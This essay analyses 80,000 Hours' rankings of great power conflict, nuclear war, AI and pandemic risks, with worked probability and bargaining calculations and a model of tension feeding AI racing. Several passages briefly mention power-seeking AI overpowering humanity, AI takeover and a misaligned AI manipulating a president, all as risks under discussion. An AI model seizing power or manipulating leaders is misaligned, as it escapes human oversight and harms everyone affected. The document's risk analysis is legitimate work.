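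Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, disagreed in a forum reply to Grilo. He accepted that nuclear war is very unlikely to kill everyone directly, and he thought Ord's estimate was too high on that point. But he argued that most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons is indirect. If a war destroyed Russia and the NATO economies, China might dominate the world while powerful AI was being built, and one dictator's values could be locked in permanently. An all-out war could also release secret stocks of biological weapons while disrupting the defences against them. Grilo replied that researchers know little about how likely lock-in is, and that he would not be surprised if the chance this century were below 1 in 100 million.

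This disagreement matters more than the one about nuclear winter. 80,000 Hours gives about a 10% chance that nuclear war kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100. If such a war raised the chance of a permanent dictatorship by one percentage point, it would add 0.1 percentage points of existential risk, ten times the profile's total. The direct risk could also grow. Shulman (2020) pointed out in *Comment on "Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction"* that the world once had over 70,000 nuclear weapons and is now rich enough to build far more.

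The two profiles also overlap. Clare's 0.025% already includes the 0.005% for nuclear weapons used in a major conflict, which is half of the nuclear profile's 0.01%. Adding the two estimates gives 0.035%, but the total is 0.030% without double counting. 80,000 Hours merged nuclear weapons into great power conflict in 2025, but Clare's total also overlaps with its other profiles, because it includes 0.005% each for biological weapons and AI. Subtracting these and the nuclear share leaves only 0.010% for conventional war and unknown future weapons. This is the "leftover" risk that Koehler had asked about in the comments on *How bad could a war get?*.

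### Preventing conflict or reducing one risk

Clare advises most people to work on a specific risk, such as a biological catastrophe, rather than on preventing war, unless they would be at least two or three times more effective at working on war. Less conflict would reduce all five of his risks at once, but his best guess is that reducing the chance of conflict by a given amount is at least ten times harder than reducing a specific risk by the same amount. By his very rough calculation, five times the benefit for ten times the difficulty is half the value.

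The calculation treats the five risks as equal, but Ord's figures are very unequal: 10 percentage points for AI, 3.33 for engineered pandemics, 0.1 for nuclear war, and 1.67 for the total contribution of great power war and the threat of it. If a team could remove 1% of any specific risk, then under Clare's tenfold penalty it could remove 0.1% of the contribution from great power war, or 0.00167 percentage points.

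| Team works on | Points removed | Compared with work on conflict |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.1 | 60 times as much |
| Engineered pandemics | 0.033 | 20 times as much |
| Nuclear war | 0.001 | 0.6 times as much |

Clare's advice becomes much stronger for AI and pandemics, but it does not hold for nuclear war, where work on conflict removes slightly more risk. Even if conflict were as easy to reduce as any other risk, AI work would remove six times as much risk as work on conflict, and pandemic work twice as much. Nuclear work would remove more than work on conflict only if conflict were at least 17 times harder to reduce.

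These ratios assume that the three specific risks are equally easy to reduce, and that removing a given fraction of conflict removes the same fraction of the harm it causes. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to nuclear work. Ord has explained that his nuclear figure allows for the collapse of civilisation but leaves out nuclear weapons' role as a risk factor, while his figure for great power war includes the effect of tension on other dangers. 80,000 Hours' own estimates are 0.01% for nuclear war and, from Clare, 0.05% to 2% for great power war. With these, nuclear work is twice as valuable as work on great power war at the bottom of Clare's range and a twentieth as valuable at the top.

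The tenfold penalty is a guess, and there is no reason for it to be the same in every comparison. Clare estimates that about 13,000 people work on preventing great power war, most of them in the US government. 80,000 Hours had earlier counted about 400 working on existential risks from AI. If progress depends on the proportional increase in effort, as in 80,000 Hours' framework, one more person adds about 32 times as much to work on AI risk as to preventing great power war. That would support a penalty well above ten in the comparison with AI. But 80,000 Hours crudely estimates that 20,000 people work on nuclear security, so crowding is no reason to prefer that field to preventing great power war.

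Solvability counts against general work on peace. Scholars of international relations still disagree about when deterrence works and whether trade makes states more peaceful, so somebody who gains influence over foreign policy may not know which policies to support. Clare therefore recommends narrower work within the field, including building expertise on the most dangerous relationships, especially between the United States and China, and developing better ways to manage crises, such as hotlines. He also recommends improving how states control nuclear, biological and AI weapons, which is also work on specific risks. For example, an expert who helped the United States and China agree on limits to military AI would reduce both the tension between them and the danger from those weapons.

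## A ranking rebuilt around AI, 2024 to 2026

When Clare added up the ways a war could cause extinction, he gave AI the same 0.005% as conventional weapons. 80,000 Hours has since reorganised its whole problem ranking around AI and expanded the great power profile to argue that competition over AI could start a war.

### How the list changed

The changes began in October 2024 with 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more*, which moved factory farming into the top group and climate change out of it, mainly because climate change had become much less neglected. Annual climate funding had reached $1.265 trillion, about ten times the funding for biosecurity and over 3,000 times that for factory farming. 80,000 Hours ranked factory farming roughly level with smaller existential risks, such as nuclear weapons, but below AI. It also created a group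 of "emerging challenges" for problems that few people work on and nobody yet understands well, including stable totalitarianism and the moral status of digital minds.

In April 2025 80,000 Hours decided to focus on the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can compete with humans on almost all cognitive tasks. It no longer investigates problems unrelated to advanced AI, and warns that its views on them are likely to go out of date. Great power conflict is still within its remit, and the profile now rates it "among the top problems we'll face as humanity develops advanced AI systems".

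The list changed most in June 2025. 80,000 Hours added AI-enabled power grabs, in which a small group uses AI to seize control and perhaps keep it for good. This entry covers much of what the entry on stable totalitarianism had covered. 80,000 Hours also merged nuclear weapons into great power conflict, because nuclear war is a large part of the worst scenarios. The merger avoids counting the same nuclear war twice, but great power conflict doesn't include every possible nuclear war. Clare considers war between India and Pakistan particularly likely for two nuclear-armed states, and Pakistan is not one of his four great powers.

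In the same revision, 80,000 Hours removed three "meta" problems from its list: building effective altruism, improving institutional decision-making, and global priorities research. It had never known how to rank them against the problems they were meant to help solve. Great power conflict stayed on the list, although it is hard to rank for much the same reason. On Ord's figures, most of the benefit of preventing it would come through lower risks from AI and pandemics, which are on the same list.

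Small Wars Journal's *What Are the Most Pressing World Problems?* (2026) reproduced the numbered list in January 2026, and the order was the same in March. By November, 80,000 Hours had split the menu on its website into "core problems" and "emerging priorities":

| Place | List, January 2026 | Core problems in the menu, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Power-seeking AI systems | Loss of control |
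| 2 | Extreme power concentration | Extreme power concentration |
| 3 | Engineered pandemics | Engineered pandemics |
| 4 | Emerging challenges | **Great power conflict** |
| 5 | **Great power conflict** | Factory farming |
| 6 | Factory farming | Global health |
| 7 | Wild animal suffering | Climate change |
| 8 | Global health | |
| 9 | Climate change | |

In March the emerging challenges were digital minds, humanity's gradual loss of influence to AI, AI tools for better decisions, space governance, and catastrophic misuse of AI. If each is counted individually, great power conflict ranked ninth. It is fourth in the November menu only because the emerging priorities, now six, are listed separately.

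80,000 Hours sets this order by judgment, not by formula. Before the 2024 revisions, Arden Koehler, then its website director, wrote in a forum reply that she started from the previous list, surveyed staff and outside advisers, and made the final decision herself. 80,000 Hours had dropped its numerical scores because its views were not based on the calculations and the scores made the ranking look more precise than it was. When a reader suggested a new scoring model based on the factors that did shape those views, Koehler was unsure it was worth the time and expected it to mislead in the same way.

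### One catastrophe under several headings

A single disaster can fall under several risks. If AI helped somebody design a pathogen that killed most of humanity, the disaster would be an engineered pandemic, whoever released the pathogen. It would also be a loss of control if a power-seeking AI system released it, catastrophic misuse if terrorists did, and great power conflict if a losing army did. 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce risks from AI* lists engineered pandemics among the risks from AI. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* includes bioweapons among the ways AI systems could overpower humanity.

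Concentration of power overlaps with war in a similar way. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* describes a person or small group using AI to take over economies, militaries and governments. A government that tried to take over a rival great power this way would probably start a war. Clare's estimate for great power conflict includes the possibility that an authoritarian victor entrenches its rule worldwide. When 80,000 Hours added power grabs to the list, it conceded that they might not be "a big additional problem" if people dealt adequately with the others.

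80,000 Hours publishes neither a combined total for the risks on its list nor a correction for overlap between them. It no longer adds up scores, so it cannot literally double-count. But someone who judges each problem separately may still give full credit for preventing the same dictatorship both to work on power concentration and to work on great power conflict.

Risk estimates can be added without overlap if they cover scenarios that exclude one another. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, divides AI risk this way. It puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 12% if AGI arrives by 2070, with 6 percentage points from loss of control and 6 from everything else, including older dangers that AI makes worse. War has no separate figure in this division because its effects are spread over both groups.

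80,000 Hours now also describes AI much as Tse described war. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* argues that rapid automation would make a range of risks more likely and harder to manage. Automated research, for example, could produce new weapons faster than anybody could build defences. On this view, AI progress is also a risk factor, and war is one of the dangers it makes worse.

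In 80,000 Hours' September 2026 debate *Will AI take power*, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argued that a takeover by AI is both more likely and worse than a takeover by humans using AI. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought considered the two risks comparable. Both favoured slowing AI down, but Davidson warned that a badly designed pause could let a president decide which companies may build what, and approve only the model loyal to the president. Grace added that a misaligned AI could manipulate such a president. A pause meant to calm an AI race between states could therefore raise the second-ranked risk, a takeover by humans using AI, and through it the first, a takeover by AI.

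### What the AI and pandemic profiles estimate

80,000 Hours considers AI the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe, but is very uncertain how likely AI is to cause one, and the estimates it cites vary widely. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked reviewers of his report on power-seeking AI for the probability that such systems cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Their answers ranged from 0.00002% to over 77%. Carlsmith's own estimate was 5%, which he later raised to over 10%. A group of experienced forecasters gave a median estimate of 0.3%, which rose to 1% after they discussed the arguments as a team.

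For pandemics, 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* reports estimates of the risk of extinction over the next hundred years from 1 in 10,000 to as much as 1 in 100. It puts most weight on the same 2022 forecasting tournament as the nuclear profile. The tournament also asked about AI, so the two risks can be compared for the same outcome and the same deadline:

| Human extinction by 2100 | Specialists | Experienced forecasters |
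|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Caused by a biological catastrophe | 1% | 0.002% |

On these figures, the overlap could change the total by a quarter at most, while the two groups disagree about AI by a factor of eight. The specialists' total is 4% if no extinction would involve both causes, and 3% if every biological extinction would also be caused by AI. The forecasters' total is 0.38% in both cases.

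The tournament's figures cover extinction from any cause, including war, but do not show how much of the risk would disappear in a more peaceful world. 80,000 Hours writes that the danger from engineered pathogens "might be especially high during great power conflicts", without saying how much higher. Rivalry can be dangerous even in peacetime. In 1979 an apparent Soviet weapons laboratory accidentally released anthrax spores over a town, killing about 60 people.

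80,000 Hours worries that the United States and China may each neglect AI safeguards to avoid losing to the other. A government may even race to reduce the risk, if it thinks its rival would build AI recklessly.

The AI profile also changes how neglected AI looks relative to peace work. The 32-fold advantage of adding one more person to AI instead of peace work was based on the old count of 400 people in AI. 80,000 Hours now thinks a few thousand people work on major AI risks. If the number is 3,000, the advantage falls to about fourfold. The case for choosing AI over peace work then depends much more on the size of the risk and how easy it is to reduce.

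### How a race could lead to war

A government might fear a rival's lead in AI because AI that can do most jobs could make the rival's economy grow at an unprecedented rate. Such AI could also design weapons, improve intelligence and logistics, or automate much of an army. The rival could win allies, too, by sharing the benefits of its AI selectively. 80,000 Hours argues that a state facing this prospect may rush its own development despite the dangers, or attack before its rival gains the advantage.

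The economist Chris Blattman, whose work Clare draws on, calls the underlying difficulty a commitment problem. When one side is gaining power quickly, it cannot credibly promise to keep today's bargain once it is stronger. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100 points, and each would lose 15 points in a war, whoever won. The state that is falling behind has a 50% chance of winning now, but only a 10% chance once its rival has advanced AI.

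- Fighting now is worth 50 − 15 = 35 points to the weaker state.
- Fighting later is worth 90 − 15 = 75 points to the stronger state, so it would concede at most 25 to avoid a war.

The weaker state does better by attacking now. If AI would only reduce its chance of winning to 30%, the rival would later concede up to 45 points, and a peaceful bargain could be better than war. Greater losses from war also favor peace. If war would take 40 points from each side, as a nuclear war might, fighting now is worth only 10 points to the weaker state, while its rival would later concede up to 50.

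Nuclear deterrence depends on being able to retaliate after an attack. An episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast examines the theory that sophisticated AI could eliminate that ability. A state that could find and disable its rival's missiles would risk much less by going to war, and the rival, expecting this, would have a stronger reason to act first.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each country up to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Clare had warned that arsenals could grow if arms control broke down, and he expects China's to grow in any case. Larger arsenals would be harder to destroy in a first strike, which might help deterrence, but they would make a war more destructive.

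### A loop between tension and AI

Ord and Clare model only how conflict affects other risks. The newer argument is that tension encourages states to race to develop AI, and that racing in turn increases tension. The American export controls that restrict China's access to advanced chips are an example of AI rivalry adding to an existing quarrel.

A simple calculation shows what the loop changes. Suppose that each unit of tension produces half a unit of racing, and each unit of racing produces half a unit of tension. A dispute over Taiwan raises tension by one unit. This adds 0.5 units of racing, which add 0.25 units of tension, and so on:

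total rise in tension = 1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 1.33

If each effect were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the total would be 2.8. If each were 1 or more, tension would keep rising until something outside the loop stopped it. The same multiplier applies to improvements, so an agreement that slowed the race would also calm relations, which would slow the race further. Such an agreement would count as progress on both AI risk and great power conflict, but a list that ranks the two separately has no obvious place for it.

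80,000 Hours gives no figure for either effect. Metaculus forecasts are weak evidence that AI has a small effect on war. The forecast for a war between the United States and China before 2035 fell by seven percentage points between 2023 and January 2025, while AI was advancing quickly. The shorter time left before 2035 explains only about two of those points. But other influences on US-China relations also changed over that period, and the later forecast is almost two years old.

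Some researchers have questioned whether "race" is the right word. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security argued that military AI did not fit the usual definition of an arms race, in which rivals increase military spending abnormally fast. AI then made up less than 1% of the American defence budget. Scharre still thought competition could push armed forces to skimp on safety testing or speed up warfare beyond human control. His definition now misses much of what worries 80,000 Hours, because private companies are spending billions to build AGI first and governments treat the result as a strategic asset. His warning about safety holds up better because it did not depend on the size of defence budgets.

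Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang took a more hopeful view of fear between rivals in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that a state making a bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or, if necessary, by striking its data centres, and that this expectation would deter it. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Critics doubted that governments would know when a rival had come close enough to justify sabotage, and feared that an attack on data centres would escalate. The nuclear comparison is weak here because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everybody can see, whereas a government sabotaging an AI project would have to strike first, on uncertain intelligence about a rival's research.

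### The timing problem

80,000 Hours has said that AGI could arrive by 2030. That leaves little time for a great power war to happen first. A 30% chance of war over the 27 years from 2023 to 2050, spread evenly, is about 1.3% a year:

chance of war within four years = 1 − 0.7^(4/27) = 5.1%

The result depends on when advanced AI arrives. In 80,000 Hours interviews published in 2026, Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, expected superintelligence in roughly two to three years, while Ord thought transformative AI was likely a decade away. The same method gives a 2.6% chance of war within two years and 12.4% within ten.

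The risk of war may not be spread evenly across the years, because the commitment problem makes those just before a breakthrough especially dangerous. But even if the annual risk tripled, the chance of war within four years would be only 15%. In the other 85% of cases, rivalry could affect the arrival of AI only through tension short of war.

Tension could matter more than war even if its effect were small. If the existential risk from AI in a calm world is Ord's 10%, and a war within four years would double it, then a 5.1% chance of war adds about half a percentage point. Tension without a war would add as much if it raised the risk from 10% to just over 10.5%. A war could even slow AI down, because the most likely cause of one between the United States and China is Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

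Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues, who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, proposed in 2026 that the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway AI self-improvement, which would delay superintelligence until 2040. Ord also thinks a treaty between the two countries is possible. At Clare's rate, waiting until 2040 would raise the chance of a war before superintelligence to about 16%. To keep the risk lower, the deal would have to ease tensions as well as slow research.

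Neither the profile nor Clare's 2022 model quantifies the effect of tension, and tension itself is difficult to measure. In 1974 Alan Newcombe and two colleagues proposed a "tensiometer" that compared a country's military spending with the amount they predicted for it. Clare knows of no attempt to develop the idea since. A measure based on defence budgets would also miss much of an AI race that private companies pay for.
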